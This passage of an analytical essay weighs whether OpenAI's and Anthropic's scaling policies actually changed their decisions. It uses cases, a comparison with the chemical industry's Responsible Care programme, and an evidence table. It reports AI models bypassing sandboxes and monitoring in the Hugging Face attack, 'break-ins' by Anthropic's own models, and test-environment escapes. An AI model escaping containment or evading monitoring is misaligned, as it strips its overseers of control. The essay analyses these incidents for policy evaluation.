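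Legal exposure is likely to influence developers' decisions more in future. By late November, AI companies faced lawsuits over loss of control of their systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Future pauses will be harder to credit to a scaling policy, because a company's lawyers will often recommend pausing too.

### What the policies did not prevent

The Hugging Face attack is the most serious evidence against OpenAI's framework because the company had foreseen the danger. In April 2025, fifteen months before the attack, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its ability to control every other risk. It had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. After the attack, OpenAI tested the safeguards it used for its public products and found that they would have prevented it. Some of the company's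 own research had weaker protection than its customers' use of the models, and the models in that research had fewer restrictions.

OpenAI could reply that the framework was never meant to prevent every break-in. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that. This is a fair defence of the framework's wording, but the same gap in monitoring could have let a more capable model do much greater damage.

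The absence of a disaster isn't good evidence that the policies work either. Nobody is known to have used a frontier model to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, but such attacks were extremely rare before these models existed. If safeguards cut the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.5%, an observer would most likely see no attack for decades with or without them. No catastrophe is known to have occurred even during the eleven months when Anthropic's biological classifiers had a gap.

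Companies with weak policies, or none, also continue to release models. xAI released Grok 4 in the summer of 2025 without the model card that its policy implied. Mistral and DeepSeek had no public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. These releases suggest what developers may do without strong commitments, which gives some support to the view that policies matter. But the companies are a poor comparison group, because most of their models were less capable than the leading American ones, and their leaders may have been less worried.

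A clause can also fail because the company reads it narrowly. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Nolan reported, OpenAI again applied a High rating as a precaution but decided that the clause on misalignment safeguards didn't cover the model. Whether or not its reading was right, the framework didn't make OpenAI do something it considered unnecessary.

### Commercial pressure and Anthropic's share listing

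A small research company's promises may become harder to keep once it has shareholders who expect growth. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion by the end of the day. Its market value later fell closer to $1 trillion. More than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety.

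Some former allies have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Former employees also said it was hard to preserve the safety culture as the staff grew beyond 5,000. These critics are informed and their complaints are serious, but they mostly object to the company's direction and don't identify a decision in which shareholders' interests overrode the policy.

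Calvin's more specific list of worrying conduct includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on faster AI research, the weakening of the RSP, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark reflects a real commercial pressure, because a company that believes it can't be safe while behind can cite safety to justify nearly anything that keeps it ahead.

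City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic responded to Coxon's resignation by saying it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and pointing to its testing and its scaling policy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still trying to create a "race to the top on safety". Amodei answered Calvin at length, calling the spending ordinary business, defending the new policy as necessary for flexibility and conceding that a few other matters had gone badly.

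Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic had taken for safety at commercial cost over the past year, which may be the most revealing evidence in the exchange. Only the biological safeguards and the published reports correspond closely to duties in the RSP. The others include the delay to Mythos, support for California's safety law, advocacy of export controls and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

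If Amodei's account is broadly right, Anthropic often makes sacrifices for what it considers safety, and its scaling policy explains only a small part of that. This may reassure Anthropic's supporters, but it is discouraging for anyone who hoped that a published policy would bind a less cautious company, or Anthropic itself under different leaders.

Anthropic's listing has not obviously reversed any safety decision so far. The company released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading, but in the same month it paused the general release of new advanced models. One month is too short to judge how much pressure shareholders will apply after a few disappointing quarters.

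### A comparison with the chemical industry

Other industries have tried voluntary safety programmes for much longer, and some have better data. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared for their reputation and expected stricter laws. The main American trade association responded with the Responsible Care programme, which required members to accept codes of practice for pollution, safety, emergency planning and similar matters. In the programme's early years, no outside body verified that members followed the codes, and they faced no serious penalty for ignoring them.

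In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. American law already required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox took these reports for 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in its industry. This let them track members and non-members over the same years.

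Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in their line of business, which suggests that some joined because they had more to fear from public criticism. Members did not improve faster than non-members afterwards, and if anything, the results indicated that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

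The study gives a reason not to judge a voluntary programme by how many companies join or how good its codes look. However, it can't fully separate the effect of joining from existing differences between members and non-members. Heavy polluters may have had problems that were harder to fix, and non-members may have become cleaner partly because the programme raised expectations for everyone.

The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Responsible Care asked every member to follow the same general codes, but a scaling policy can name a particular danger and the safeguard it requires. A specific clause makes it easier to connect a decision with a promise, as with ASL-3. Chemical companies also released measurable amounts of pollution every year, while the disasters that scaling policies address are rare or have never happened. And only a handful of developers work on frontier AI, too few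 for the kind of statistical analysis that was useful for chemical companies.

King and Lenox could check the industry's claims because a law required members and non-members to report the same measurements. AI developers face no equivalent requirement. A register for AI might record every serious escape from a test environment, every failure of a required safeguard and the results of standard tests on each major model, whether or not its developer had a scaling policy. With several years of such records, researchers could at least see whether developers that made stronger promises had fewer failures.

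### How strong the evidence is in each case

In the table, "strong" means that a decision probably meets all three conditions. "Partial" means that a clause applied, but the cost or the policy's influence is doubtful. "Weak" means that no clause clearly applied or that something else explains the decision better. The grades rate the evidence that the policy influenced the decision, so a wise decision can still be graded "weak".

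| Decision | Clause | Cost | Main rival explanation | Evidence that the policy changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Applied, because Anthropic couldn't place the model safely below the threshold | Large security effort, extra computing, blocked legitimate questions | Anthropic's own concern about biological weapons | Strong |
| High biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Applied once OpenAI chose to treat the product as High | Real but hard to size, with no clear delay | Concern among staff, and Anthropic's example | Partial |
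| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None, as Anthropic itself stated | Probably large | Obvious danger from cyberattacks | Weak |
| Controls and limits on GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Applied, though the full halt hardly came into force | Paused work, extra computing, interruptions for customers | The Hugging Face attack | Partial, and strongest for the extra internal monitoring |
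| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | Related safeguards already required, but no clear duty to pause | Large | The Hugging Face attack | Weak |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Possibly the duty to guard against misalignment | Large | Earlier incidents and official investigations | Weak |
| Anthropic's paused training environments, summer 2026 | None that clearly applied | Several weeks of delayed work | Break-ins by its own models | Weak |
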